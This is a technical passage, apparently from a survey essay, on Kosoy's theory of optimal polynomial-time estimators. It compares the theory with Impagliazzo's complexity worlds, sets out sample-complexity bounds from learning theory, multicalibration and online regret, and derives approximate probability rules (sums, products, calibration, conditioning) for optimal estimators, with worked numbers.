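The question resembles the one that separates Impagliazzo's worlds. Impagliazzo notes that whether we live in Heuristica basically depends on one average-case complete problem. In Heuristica, a fast method solves almost all instances of that problem, while some NP-complete problem remains hard in the worst case. In Kosoy's terms, a version of Heuristica is the world where the complete problem for SampNP has a uniform perfect estimator. The problem then trivially has an optimal estimator, because a perfect estimator is optimal. The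 assumption about unary languages would rule this world out, since such an estimator would decide them in quasi-polynomial time.

If no perfect estimator exists, an optimal one might still exist, and whether it does would divide the remaining worlds in a new way. In Pessiland, for example, there might be an estimator whose probabilities no efficient competitor could noticeably improve on. Or there might be a better estimator for every estimator, so that polynomial-time reasoners in Pessiland would have no best estimate of the answers they can't compute.

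Researchers have not ruled out Heuristica without extra assumptions. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* builds on a partial result that Hirahara proved in 2021 for the polynomial hierarchy, a class that contains NP. If every problem in the hierarchy is easy on typical inputs, then algorithms can solve all of them on every input in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. The theorem does not apply if only the problems in NP are easy on typical inputs.

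There is some reason to think that constant advice is not enough for the complete problem. Take an infinite list of unary languages in NP, and let a question of size k concern the i-th language with probability 2^(−i). At each size, five bits of advice can store the answers for five languages, and six bits can store the answers for six. Suppose that no quasi-polynomial algorithm can compute these answers or narrow down their possible combinations. Then, however many bits an estimator uses, a competitor with enough additional bits beats it by a fixed amount over more squarings of the budget than the averaged tolerance permits. More advice would then allow endless improvement, as more time did before, and the complete problem would inherit this. But the argument assumes that many unrelated hard languages exist, which is stronger than assuming that one does.

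Kosoy acknowledges that constant advice complicates the comparison with Impagliazzo's worlds and believes that a natural version of the question would use no advice, but does not formulate that version.

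## How small the slack can be when the reasoner learns from samples

Computing time and the number of examples both limit the accuracy of a reasoner that learns from examples. Any finite sample leaves some doubt about the process that produced it, and in the worst case this doubt shrinks only polynomially in the number of examples, which is too slow for negligible slack.

### A coin with an unknown bias

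Suppose a reasoner watches m tosses of a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p, and then estimates the probability of heads on the next toss. If it reports r, its expected squared error exceeds that of someone who knows p by (r − p)². The natural choice for r is the share of heads so far, which gives an average excess error of p(1 − p)/m, or 1/(4m) for a fair coin.

Always reporting 1/2 would be better for a fair coin but worse for others, so the fair comparison is each method's worst case over all p. With h heads in m tosses, the report

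$$r = \frac{h+\sqrt m/2}{m+\sqrt m}$$

has the same average excess error for every p, namely 1/(4(√m + 1)²). It is also the best report for someone whose initial beliefs about p follow a certain distribution centred on 1/2. A method with a smaller worst case would beat it on average over that distribution, which is impossible. After a million tosses, the best worst case is therefore 2.495 × 10⁻⁷, hardly below the 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the simple share of heads.

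A polynomial-time reasoner can only look at polynomially many tosses. With k³ tosses, its excess error is about 1/(4k³), which is not negligible. At k = 10,000, this is 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. Reaching 2^(−√k), or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, would take about 3 × 10²⁹ tosses. If p were the same at every size, a program could contain it. But if p changes with k in a way the reasoner cannot compute, it has to learn p again at each size, while a competitor may receive p as advice.

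This limit applies to learning from data alone. For example, if each toss tests whether a random assignment satisfies a logical formula, a reasoner with enough time could count the satisfying assignments instead of sampling them.

The loss is also small when the reasoner keeps learning. If it predicts each toss of a fair coin from the share of heads so far, its total excess loss grows like (ln T)/4 over T tosses. This total is about 3.6 after a million tosses and 5.3 after a billion. A constant slack of 1/1,000 would allow a total excess loss of a million over a billion questions.

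### Choosing among rules

Most learning problems require a choice among many rules. Suppose a class contains N rules that answer yes or no, and a learner picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on n random examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed error rate of any one rule differs from its true rate by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). If

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

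then with probability at least 1 − δ all N observed rates are within ε/2 of the truth, and the chosen rule is at most ε worse than the best one. Learning theorists call this an agnostic PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct").

In the realizable case, where some rule is always right, learning takes far fewer examples. A rule with an error rate above ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples are enough. With about a million rules (N = 2²⁰) and ε = δ = 1%, the formulas give about 383,000 examples in the agnostic case and 1,850 in the realizable one. Reducing ε to 0.1% raises these numbers to 38 million and 18,500.

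For infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces log N. It is the largest number of questions on which the rules in the class can produce every pattern of answers. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) restates the classical result for learners that must handle every distribution. If the VC dimension is finite, the best guaranteed excess error shrinks like 1/√n, so the number of examples needed for excess error ε grows like 1/ε². If it is infinite, the worst-case excess error does not tend to zero.

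### Following expert forecasters

Similar guarantees hold without random examples. Suppose N forecasters each make a prediction in each of T rounds, each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, and the answers may follow any pattern. A learner starts by giving each forecaster a weight of 1. In each round, it picks a forecaster at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follows that forecaster's prediction. It then multiplies each forecaster's weight by e^(−η·loss), using that forecaster's loss in the round.

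Let L be the learner's expected total loss and L* the best forecaster's loss. The final total weight is at least e^(−ηL*), since the best forecaster alone has that much. By Hoeffding's lemma, a round in which the learner's expected loss is ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ+η²/8). The total starts at N, so

$$e^{-\eta L^*}\le N e^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

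With η = √(8 ln N/T), the regret L − L* is at most √(T ln N/2). For N = 2²⁰ and T = 1,000,000, this is about 2,633, or 0.0026 per round. Multiplying the number of rounds by 100 reduces the average by only a factor of 10. The √T is unavoidable if the loss is the share of wrong guesses. On fair coin tosses, luck alone puts the better of two gamblers, one always betting on heads and the other on tails, about 399 ahead of any learner after a million rounds. (The bound also requires each answer to arrive before the next prediction, which fails when delays are unbounded.)

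Squared error, the measure in Kosoy's theory, allows a much better bound. Let the learner report the weighted average r of the forecasts, with η = 1/2. For an answer y between 0 and 1, the function e^(−(r−y)²/2) is concave in r, so its value at the average forecast is at least the average of its values at the individual forecasts. In each round, e^(−ℓ/2) is therefore at least the factor by which the total weight shrinks. Multiplying over all rounds gives

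$$L-L^*\le 2\ln N.$$

For a million forecasters this is 27.7, however many rounds there are.

The same idea could improve Kosoy's sampling estimator. The estimator chooses a single program, which can add as much as 0.46 to the slack at a budget of a million steps. If it instead combined the programs by weight and averaged the forecasts from successive stages of its sample of 722 examples, the expected loss from learning would be at most 27.7/723, or 0.038. The slack against rivals with polynomially more time would remain.

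These bounds apply to the number of examples, not to computing time. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, but 2 ln N is only 1,386, so a million rounds are enough to bring the average regret against all of them down to 0.0014. However, the learner has to keep track of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ weights. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, cites a theorem by Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren that even with a subroutine that finds the best forecaster for any past data, no algorithm can make average regret vanish against every adversary in much less than √N time. Here √N is 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. Computing time is also the obstacle to predicting the hidden bit of a one-way function, which no efficient learner can do however many solved examples it has.

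### Rates for one distribution at a time

In a worst-case rate, the worst distribution can change with the number of examples. Suppose two rules disagree on a share s of the questions, and the learner uses the wrong one until it sees an example on which they differ. Its expected error after n examples is s(1 − s)^n. For any fixed s, this falls exponentially with n. When s = 0.001, for example, the error is 0.00037 after 1,000 examples and 2 × 10⁻¹² after 20,000. But if s can depend on n, setting s = 1/n makes the error about 0.37/n, so the worst case over all distributions falls only like 1/n.

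In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) asked how fast a learner can improve if the distribution stays fixed and the constants in the rate may depend on it. They proved that, in the realizable case, every class with at least three rules has one of three optimal rates: exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

Threshold rules, which answer yes when a number is at least t, can be learned at either of the faster rates, depending on which numbers are allowed. If all the numbers and thresholds are natural numbers, the learner only needs to see the largest number below t that can occur and the smallest that is at least t. Each has a fixed probability, so the chance of missing either one falls exponentially with the number of examples, n. On the real line, examples can keep coming closer to t, so there may be no such nearest numbers, and the best rate is 1/n.

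Bousquet and colleagues explain the difference with infinite trees of questions. In a Littlestone tree, each question depends on the answers so far, and every finite series of answers agrees with some rule in the class. Thresholds on the real line have an infinite tree, because one can keep halving the interval that may contain t. Thresholds on the natural numbers have no infinite tree, because a yes at any number leaves only finitely many possible values of t. A VCL tree is similar, but each step has one more question than the last, and every combination of answers has to be possible.

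The class of all rules (with minor technical restrictions) has an infinite VCL tree. Charles Stone showed in 1977 that some learning methods are universally consistent, meaning that their error tends to the lowest possible value under every distribution. But for any method and any function that tends to zero, such as 1/log log n, there is a realizable distribution on which the method's error is at least that large infinitely often. For such a class, data can guarantee that the slack vanishes, but not that it vanishes at any particular rate.

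Hanneke and Moran extended the theory to the agnostic case, where the rates measure excess error over the best rule in the class:

| Class of rules | Realizable rate | Agnostic rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, without an infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) |
| With an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | o(1/√n) |
| With an infinite VCL tree | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

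Here e^(−o(n)) means almost exponential. The term o(1/√n) means that the excess error eventually falls below every constant multiple of 1/√n, but with no guaranteed margin.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the rule that best fits the sample, does not always achieve these rates. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) studies ERM's rates in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) finds only three possible rates: e^(−n), o(1/√n) and arbitrarily slow. So on an infinite class whose optimal rate is almost exponential, ERM is slower than the best method. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with $Q$-Aggregation* (2026) examines whether one learner can achieve both the faster rates for fixed distributions and the worst-case guarantee.

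An exponential rate sometimes gives negligible slack from data. If the answers contain no errors and any two rules disagree either never or on at least a share 1/k of the questions, then a given wrong rule fits all of k² examples with probability at most about e^(−k). But in Kosoy's setting the distribution changes with k, so the constants in a universal rate may get worse as fast as the number of examples grows. A universal rate alone therefore gives no guarantee about the slack.

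### Errors that no efficient test can detect

Kosoy also defines a stronger form of optimality. Let S be any polynomial-time test with bounded output that sees the question x and the estimate P(x). The condition requires

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[(P(x)-f(x))\,S(x,P(x))]\big|\le\varepsilon(k)$$

for some ε within the error tolerance, which may depend on S. If this fails, the test can tell to some extent whether the estimator is too high or too low. For example, suppose a walker reports 22% for every number that is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A test that outputs 1 on multiples of 7 and 0 otherwise has a correlation of 0.22/7, or about 0.031, with the error. Reporting 0 on these multiples would lower the mean squared error by 0.22²/7, or about 0.007.

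The stronger condition implies ordinary optimality. For any competitor Q,

$$\mathbb{E}[(P-f)^2]\le\mathbb{E}[(Q-f)^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}[(P-Q)(P-f)],$$

and P − Q is itself an efficient test, so the last term is within the tolerance. In the other direction, suppose a test with outputs between −1 and 1 has correlation c with the error. Replacing P with P − cS lowers the squared error by at least c². If P's slack is at most ε, then c is at most √ε, so a slack of 0.0001 still allows a correlation of 0.01. (The estimator's competitors need a very small amount of advice to choose the size and sign of this correction.)

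Computer scientists arrived at almost the same condition while studying how to judge predictions about individual people. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a medical board that receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from a predictor's probabilities. The predictor passes if no test in a given class can tell the two cases apart by more than ε. Let p*(x) be the true probability for patient x and A(x, y) the test's verdict when it sees outcome y. Its verdicts in the two cases differ on average by

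$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*(x)-P(x))\,(A(x,1)-A(x,0))\big],$$

which is Kosoy's correlation with A(x, 1) − A(x, 0) as the test.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. The board may see only files and outcomes, see the predicted probabilities as well, query the predictor about other patients, or read its code. They show that the condition at the lowest level is equivalent to multiaccuracy, which requires the average prediction to be right within every group in a given collection. When the board also sees the predictions, the condition is equivalent to multicalibration, which requires, for example, that about 30% of the members of each group who receive a prediction of 30% have the outcome. Kosoy's test also receives the question and the estimate. If the estimator is deterministic, a polynomial-time test can also run the estimator on other questions.

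The important difference is whether the tests or the predictor comes first. Dwork and colleagues fix the tests, then build a predictor that may be more complex than any of them. One way is to start with a predictor that always outputs 1/2 and correct it whenever a test's correlation with the error exceeds ε. Each correction can lower the squared error by at least ε². On yes-or-no questions the squared error starts at 1/4, so at most 1/(4ε²) corrections are possible, or 2,500 for ε = 0.01. A predictor of size on the order of s/ε² is therefore always enough against tests of circuit size s, even if the board sees its predictions.

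Kosoy's definition requires a single estimator to pass every polynomial-time test, including tests that take much longer to run than the estimator does. We may therefore have to keep correcting the estimator against slower and slower tests forever, as in the problems where improvement never ends.

The predictor's size also depends on the tolerance ε. With s = k² and ε = 1/k, the size is about k⁴. With ε = 2^(−√k), the size is about 10²⁵ at k = 1,000 and grows faster than any polynomial. If the tests may query the predictor q times, the predictor that Dwork and colleagues construct has size s·q^(O(1/ε²)), which is polynomial only when ε stays fixed. They also show that, under plausible complexity assumptions, the size cannot be polynomial in both the tests' complexity and 1/ε at the two highest levels of access.

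### When a predictor passes every test but predicts nothing

A limited class of tests can fail to detect a useless predictor. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to this. Someone tosses 100 fair coins, and the task is to predict the last one from a record of all 100. The tests may look only at the number of heads. A predictor that reports the first coin's result passes every such test, because the tests cannot distinguish the first coin from the last. But it is right only half the time, so its squared error is 0.5. Predicting the share of heads among all 100 coins, which the class can compute, gives a squared error of 0.2475.

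This does not contradict Kosoy's proof that passing every test implies optimality. That proof uses P − Q as a test, and here P − Q depends on the first coin in particular, which is not available to tests in this class. Tests that can use the predictor's output also detect the problem, since the last coin lands heads only half the time when the predictor reports certainty.

Casacuberta and colleagues nevertheless prove that multiaccuracy and agnostic learning are equally hard up to a polynomial factor. Earlier work showed that on the order of 1/ε² calls to an agnostic learner are enough to make a predictor multiaccurate to within ε. Conversely, Casacuberta and colleagues show that about 1/ε⁵ calls to a multiaccuracy method with accuracy on the order of ε² are enough for agnostic learning. Their algorithm obtains new predictors that stay accurate at each value of the combined earlier predictions,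 then averages them so that their useless parts cancel out. The number of calls is large, on the order of 10¹⁰ for ε = 0.01, but it is polynomial in 1/ε, so a class that is hard to learn is also hard to imitate.

### What multicalibration costs

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration and showed that an algorithm can find the necessary corrections by calling a weak agnostic learner. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settled how many examples multicalibration needs, proving that 1/ε³ are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε. With a fixed number of groups, about 1/ε² are enough. Ordinary calibration also needs only about 1/ε², because a predictor can report the overall average for everyone.

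Earlier algorithms needed between 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε¹⁰ examples, and the one that reaches 1/ε³ goes through all the groups one by one. Okoroafor gives an algorithm that avoids this by using an ERM subroutine. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and taking a class of VC dimension d = 1,000, the costs for ε = 0.01 are roughly as follows:

| Guarantee | Examples | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall | 1/ε² | 10⁴ |
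| Multicalibration, going through the class | 1/ε³ + d/ε² | 1.1 × 10⁷ |
| Multicalibration through an ERM subroutine | d/ε³ | 10⁹ |

The ERM method also makes about d/ε⁶ calls to the subroutine, or 10¹⁵ here. Okoroafor proves that any learner that saves computing time by making only polynomially many such calls, and has no other access to the class, needs the extra examples when d is between about 1/ε and some polynomial in 1/ε.

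Checking a multicalibrated predictor can also be harder than producing one. Okoroafor shows that for some classes, closely approximating a given predictor's multicalibration error is NP-hard, even though ERM takes linear time. Predicting more than an average also requires more examples. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) shows that about 1/ε⁴ examples are necessary for the mean together with the mean absolute deviation, and about 1/ε⁵ for the mean, variance and skewness.

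Many decisions require less. An omnipredictor gives probabilities that people with different aims can all use to make nearly optimal decisions. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) shows that learning one takes hardly more examples than minimizing a single loss. The algorithm relies on a weaker property called proper calibration. According to the Fields Institute's *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, this property needs only logarithmically more samples than the easiest statistical learning tasks. All these sample requirements are polynomial in 1/ε, so a polynomial number of samples is enough for polynomially small error but not for negligible error.

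### Kosoy's move to explicit regret bounds

Two 2025 papers on online learning replace the averaged tolerance of Kosoy's earlier existence theorems with explicit functions of the number of rounds. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learners that predict a set of possible answers, such as the emojis that might suit a message. A prediction is correct if it contains the actual answer and only answers that the true hypothesis allows. The learner can tell when its set left out the actual answer, but it may never find out that the set included an answer the true hypothesis rules out.

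Kosoy proves that the lowest possible number of mistakes in N rounds either stays bounded, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N. In the bounded case, it equals the ambiguous Littlestone dimension, which comes from a more general kind of question tree.

A simple example shows where √N comes from. Suppose every answer is 0 or 1. One unknown question always has the answer 1, and every other question can have either. A learner can predict "0 or 1" for each question until that question has had √N answers of 1 and no 0, and then predict only 1 until a 0 appears. It makes at most about √N mistakes on the question whose answer is always 1. Each wrong switch on another question takes √N rounds, so there are at most √N wrong switches. For N = 1,000,000 rounds, the learner makes at most about 2,000 mistakes, and Kosoy's lower bound is 1,000. The theorems assume that one of the hypotheses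 is true. Kosoy leaves the agnostic case open and reports that classical methods do not seem to apply to it.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), which Kosoy announced as "infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory", deals with actions rather than predictions. Each hypothesis assigns to every action a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an adversary may choose any distribution from the set in each round. A robot could therefore model objects precisely and people only loosely. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case.

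The main upper bound has the form

$$\text{regret}\le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

Here β bounds the total error of the agent's estimates, and α bounds the total amount by which they overestimate reward, each with probability at least 1 − δ. The decision-estimation coefficient dec_ε measures how much reward per round the agent may miss under hypotheses that its actions can barely distinguish from its current estimate.

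To make the estimates, Appel and Kosoy use a prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis and an extra, pessimistic bettor that profits when the market overestimates rewards. The prices keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so none of them can go on profiting forever. This resembles a logical inductor, but with finitely many hypotheses and immediate feedback it gives explicit limits:

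$$\beta\le\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},\qquad \alpha\le\sqrt T\,\Big(2\sqrt{\ln 2}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big),$$

where N is the number of hypotheses. With N = 2²⁰, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.001, β is about 21.5 and α about 5,400. If dec_ε equals ε, the regret is at most about 16,600, or 0.017 per round.

Their results also show when a polynomial rate is possible. If dec_ε shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T, then regret grows at most like T^q for some q below 1, so average regret is polynomially small. If dec_ε shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves this. The upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, but they are close enough to separate the two cases.

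For robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary can partly influence how the environment changes from state to state, Appel and Kosoy reduce the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T with only polynomial dependence on the problem's size. These bounds show how fast an agent could learn with unlimited computing time.

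## What survives when estimates are combined or conditioned

Probabilities are useful partly because we can add them for mutually exclusive outcomes, multiply them for independent events, and revise them when we learn something new. The walker started at 6% and raised it to 22% in three revisions, because the number was not a multiple of 2, 3 or 5. Kosoy proves that optimal estimates obey approximate versions of these rules. But some operations increase the slack, and under some tolerances the result may no longer be optimal.

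### Squared error and correlation

Most of the proofs use the stronger form of optimality, which requires the correlation between the error P − f and every efficient test S, meaning the average of their product, to be within the tolerance. This average behaves like the inner product of two vectors, so P's error is almost at right angles to every efficient test. We can call such an estimator orthogonal.

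Every orthogonal estimator is optimal (Theorem 2.2). Conversely, every optimal estimator is orthogonal, but the slack grows from ε to its square root (Theorem 2.1). The proof of Theorem 2.1 compares P with the corrected estimator P − tS, where t is about √ε in size and has the same sign as the correlation between P's error and S.

The competitor needs the sign and approximate size of t. Kosoy rounds t to a power of two and stores the exponent as advice, which takes only a few bits. With ε = 1/k and k = 1,000, for example, t is about 2⁻⁵. For slack of 1/k, a program can compute t = 1/√k itself, so the only advice it needs is one bit for the sign. An estimator that is optimal without advice also matches competitors with one bit of advice, so in this case the theorem extends to uniform estimators. It also extends to them for negligible slack, if we try t = k^(−d) for each fixed d.

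A better proof could not remove the square root. Suppose the best guesser for a hidden bit is right with probability 1/2 + 1/√k. As we saw, the constant 1/2 can count as optimal with slack 1/k. But a test that outputs 1 or −1 according to the guess has a correlation of exactly 1/√k with the constant's error. At k = 1,000, the slack is 0.001 and the correlation is about 0.032.

The effect of the square root depends on the tolerance:

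- Negligible slack stays negligible, since k^d·√ε is the square root of k^(2d)·ε, which tends to zero.
- Slack of order 1/k becomes slack of order 1/√k. To end with 1/k, we have to start with 1/k².
- If the user sets an accuracy parameter a, running the estimator with a² in place of a makes up for the loss. This takes polynomially more time.
- Slack that tends to zero at every size still does so, but more slowly. At k = 1,000,000, 1/log log k is 0.23 and its square root 0.48.

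The result may fall outside the averaged tolerance $\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{uni}}$. For example, a slack of 1/(log log t)² is within it, but the square root, 1/log log t, is not. The average slack over budgets up to T still tends to zero for each k, because the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average. But this average may fall only as fast as 1/√(log log T), which is too slow. A polynomial increase in the budget does not help, since squaring t adds only 1 to log log t.

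The averaged tolerance in *Optimal predictor schemes*, an early version of the theory, required only that the average slack tend to zero, so taking a square root never led outside it. Later versions also required a rate of convergence. To allow for square roots, *Reflection with optimal predictors* introduced a weaker kind of optimality, in which the slack may be any fixed positive power of a function within the tolerance. This allows as many square roots as the theorems require, but the rate deteriorates quickly. For example, three square roots turn a slack of 1/256 into 1/2.

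### Sums and rival estimators

If P₁ and P₂ are orthogonal estimators for f₁ and f₂, then P₁ + P₂ is an orthogonal estimator for f₁ + f₂, because the correlation of its error with any test is at most the sum of the correlations for P₁ and P₂. When f₁ and f₂ represent mutually exclusive outcomes, such as "prime" and "product of two primes", this is the addition rule for probabilities.

Kosoy points out that we may first have to turn optimal estimators into orthogonal ones, which costs a square root. For sums we can avoid this. Let Q be any competitor for f₁ + f₂. Then Q − P₂ is an estimator for f₁, and Q − P₁ is one for f₂. Compare P₁ with the average of P₁ and Q − P₂, and P₂ with the average of P₂ and Q − P₁. If the slacks in these comparisons are ε₁ and ε₂, adding the two inequalities and expanding the squares gives

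$$\mathbb{E}[(P_1+P_2-f_1-f_2)^2]\le\mathbb{E}[(Q-f_1-f_2)^2]+2(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2).$$

So the sum of two optimal estimators is optimal in every fall space, including $\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{uni}}$.

The same holds for any fixed number of estimates, but not always for a number that grows with k. If we add k orthogonal estimates with slack 1/k each, the bound on the correlation is 1, which is useless. If the slacks are negligible instead, their sum is also negligible, provided that a single negligible function bounds them all.

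Averaging also shows how far two optimal estimators P and Q for the same problem can differ. For any two estimators,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}-f\Big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(P-f)^2]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(Q-f)^2]-\tfrac14\mathbb{E}[(P-Q)^2].$$

If P and Q differ a lot, their average has a noticeably smaller error than at least one of them. But the average is itself an efficient competitor, so

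$$\mathbb{E}[(P-Q)^2]\le 2(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2).$$

Kosoy's uniqueness theorem (Theorem 5.3) is the same kind of result for orthogonal estimators, and its proof tests both estimators, P and Q, against their difference P − Q. *Reflection with optimal predictors* has an earlier version for optimal estimators, but its error bound is weaker by a square root, a loss that the averaging argument avoids.

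With slacks of 1/k at k = 1,000, the mean squared difference is at most 0.004, so the two estimates typically differ by no more than about 0.06. With slacks of 1/log log k, the bound at the same k is 1.2. Two estimators could then give opposite answers with complete confidence to every question of that size and both still count as optimal.

### Independent events

Suppose someone publishes the outputs of a one-way function for two separate secrets, each with its own hidden bit. The constant 1/2 is an optimal estimate for each bit, so the probability that both are 1 should be 1/4. Theorem 3.4 proves a multiplication rule of this kind.

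Kosoy considers the case where the second answer gives an efficient program no usable information about the first. Classical independence doesn't help here, because each question already determines its answer. In the simplest version (Corollary 3.2), two questions x₁ and x₂ are drawn separately. One efficient program can generate questions like x₁, and another can generate questions like x₂ together with their answers. If P₁ and P₂ are orthogonal estimators for f₁ and f₂, then P₁P₂ is an orthogonal estimator for f₁f₂.

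The proof splits the error of the product into two parts:

$$P_1P_2-f_1f_2=P_1\,(P_2-f_2)+f_2\,(P_1-f_1).$$

For any test S, the first part uses S·P₁, which is an efficient test against P₂, so the correlation is small. In the second part, S·f₂ may not be an efficient test against P₁, because computing f₂ may be infeasible. But a program that tests P₁ on x₁ can generate its own second question together with the answer, and using that answer in place of f₂ gives the same result on average. The total slack is therefore the sum of the two slacks, up to errors in generating the questions and answers.

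If the two questions are about the same hidden bit, the correct probability that both answers are 1 is 1/2, but the product rule would give 1/4. The theorem excludes this case because its general version requires an efficient program that starts from the information relevant to the first answer and generates the rest of the question together with the second answer. Here, that program would have to compute the hidden bit from the published information.

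Like the sum rule, the product rule holds for optimal estimators without a square root in the error bound. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1 and the generating programs make no errors. Then a competitor Q for the product yields a competitor for each factor. The competitor for f₁ generates a second question with answer a and outputs P₁ − ½(P₁P₂ − Q)·a. The competitor for f₂ generates a first question and outputs P₂ − ½(P₁P₂ − Q)·P₁. By the same algebra as before, the slack of the product is at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂).

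### Calibration

If a forecaster gives each of 60 people a 70% to 80% probability of being married, we expect about 42 to 48 of them to be married. Forecasts that meet such expectations are well calibrated.

Suppose an optimal estimator's reports fall within some interval on a share α of the questions, and on these questions they are too high by b on average. A competitor can subtract b from the reports in this group and leave the others alone. This lowers the mean squared error by αb², so αb² ≤ ε and

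$$|b|\le\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}.$$

The true average in the group therefore lies within about √(ε/α) of the interval. Kosoy rounds b to fit it into the advice, which adds a factor of 4/3 under the root.

If a tenth of the reports are between 70% and 80% and the slack is 0.001, the margin is 10 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. If the group makes up only 1/k of the questions and the slack is 1/k, the margin is 100 percentage points, so the theorem doesn't narrow down the true share at all. With slack 2^(−√k) and k = 1,000, the margin for a group of that size is 0.05 percentage points.

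The direct argument gives a smaller margin than first turning P into an orthogonal estimator. With slack 1/k² and a group of share α = 1/k, the direct margin is 1/√k, or about 0.03 at k = 1,000. Converting P first gives a margin of 1, because that argument divides the square root of the slack by α. Theorem 3.1 covers any group that an efficient program can recognise, so optimal estimators are also approximately multicalibrated, except on very small groups.

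### Conditioning on what a program can check

If a fast program can check whether a question meets a condition L, the original estimator P also works as the conditional estimator. Let α be the probability of L, and suppose a competitor Q beats P by δ on the questions that meet L. A competitor that uses Q on those questions and P on all others then beats P by αδ overall. So if P's overall slack is ε, its slack on L is at most ε/α.

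The walker's conditions, that a number has no factor of 2, 3 or 5, leave 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15 of all numbers. Conditioning on them multiplies both the probability that a number is prime and the bound on the slack by 15/4. An estimator with a slack of 0.001 on all numbers may therefore have a slack as large as 0.00375 on the remaining ones.

Kosoy proves a more general version in which an efficient program gives each question a weight, and the new distribution draws questions in proportion to their weights. P remains optimal, but its slack is inversely proportional to the average weight. Kosoy proves this by considering the questions above each level of weight in turn and adding up the results. An optimal estimator therefore remains optimal when the mix of questions changes moderately, as long as the changes don't concentrate on questions that used to be rare.

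### Conditioning on what nobody can check

Often no fast program can tell whether the condition in a conditional probability holds. For example, we might want the probability that a number has a factor ending in 1, given that it is composite, without being able to tell whether it is composite. Classical probability theory finds the probability of f given L by dividing the probability of "L and f" by the probability of L. Theorem 3.3 applies the same division to orthogonal estimators.

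Let P_L be an orthogonal estimator for L and P_Lf one for "L and f". These two estimates can be inconsistent, because P_Lf may sometimes be larger than P_L, but the total excess is very small. An efficient test can recognise the questions where this happens, so the total of P_Lf on those questions must be close to the true total for "L and f". That total is no larger than the true total for L, which must be close to the total of P_L. Kosoy therefore limits the ratio R = P_Lf/P_L to the possible range of f without significant loss of accuracy.

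Write χ for the function that is 1 when L holds and 0 when it doesn't. Since P_Lf is close to P_L·R, we have approximately

$$\chi\,(R-f)=(P_{Lf}-\chi f)-(P_L-\chi)\,R.$$

Both terms on the right have a small correlation with every efficient test, so the error of R on questions in L does too. This correlation is of order ε when we average over all questions. To average only over L, we divide by α, so the slack of the conditional estimate is of order ε/α.

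Getting a joint estimator from a conditional one is easier than the reverse. Theorem 3.2 shows that multiplying P_L by a conditional estimator gives an orthogonal estimator for "L and f". The conditional estimator can have an error tolerance of ε/α, because its errors count on only a share α of the questions and so add just ε to the total.

### An event of probability 1/k

The events a reasoner conditions on quickly become improbable as it learns more. Suppose k = 1,024, and let L be the event that ten independent hidden bits, each with probability 1/2 of being 1, are all 1. Then L has probability 1/k. Let f be the event that an eleventh such bit is 1. The right estimates are 1/k for L and 1/(2k) for "L and f", so the conditional probability of f given L is 1/2.

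If the slack ε(k) is negligible, it remains negligible after conditioning multiplies it by k. For example, if ε(k) = 2^(−√k), then kε(k) is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ at k = 1,024.

With orthogonal slack of order 1/k, the bound after conditioning is a constant, which guarantees nothing. An estimator for "L and f" that always reports 0 is within the tolerance, since its error has a correlation of at most 1/(2k) with any test. Dividing 0 by 1/k, the probability of L, gives a conditional estimate of 0, so the reasoner would be certain that a practically random bit is not 1.

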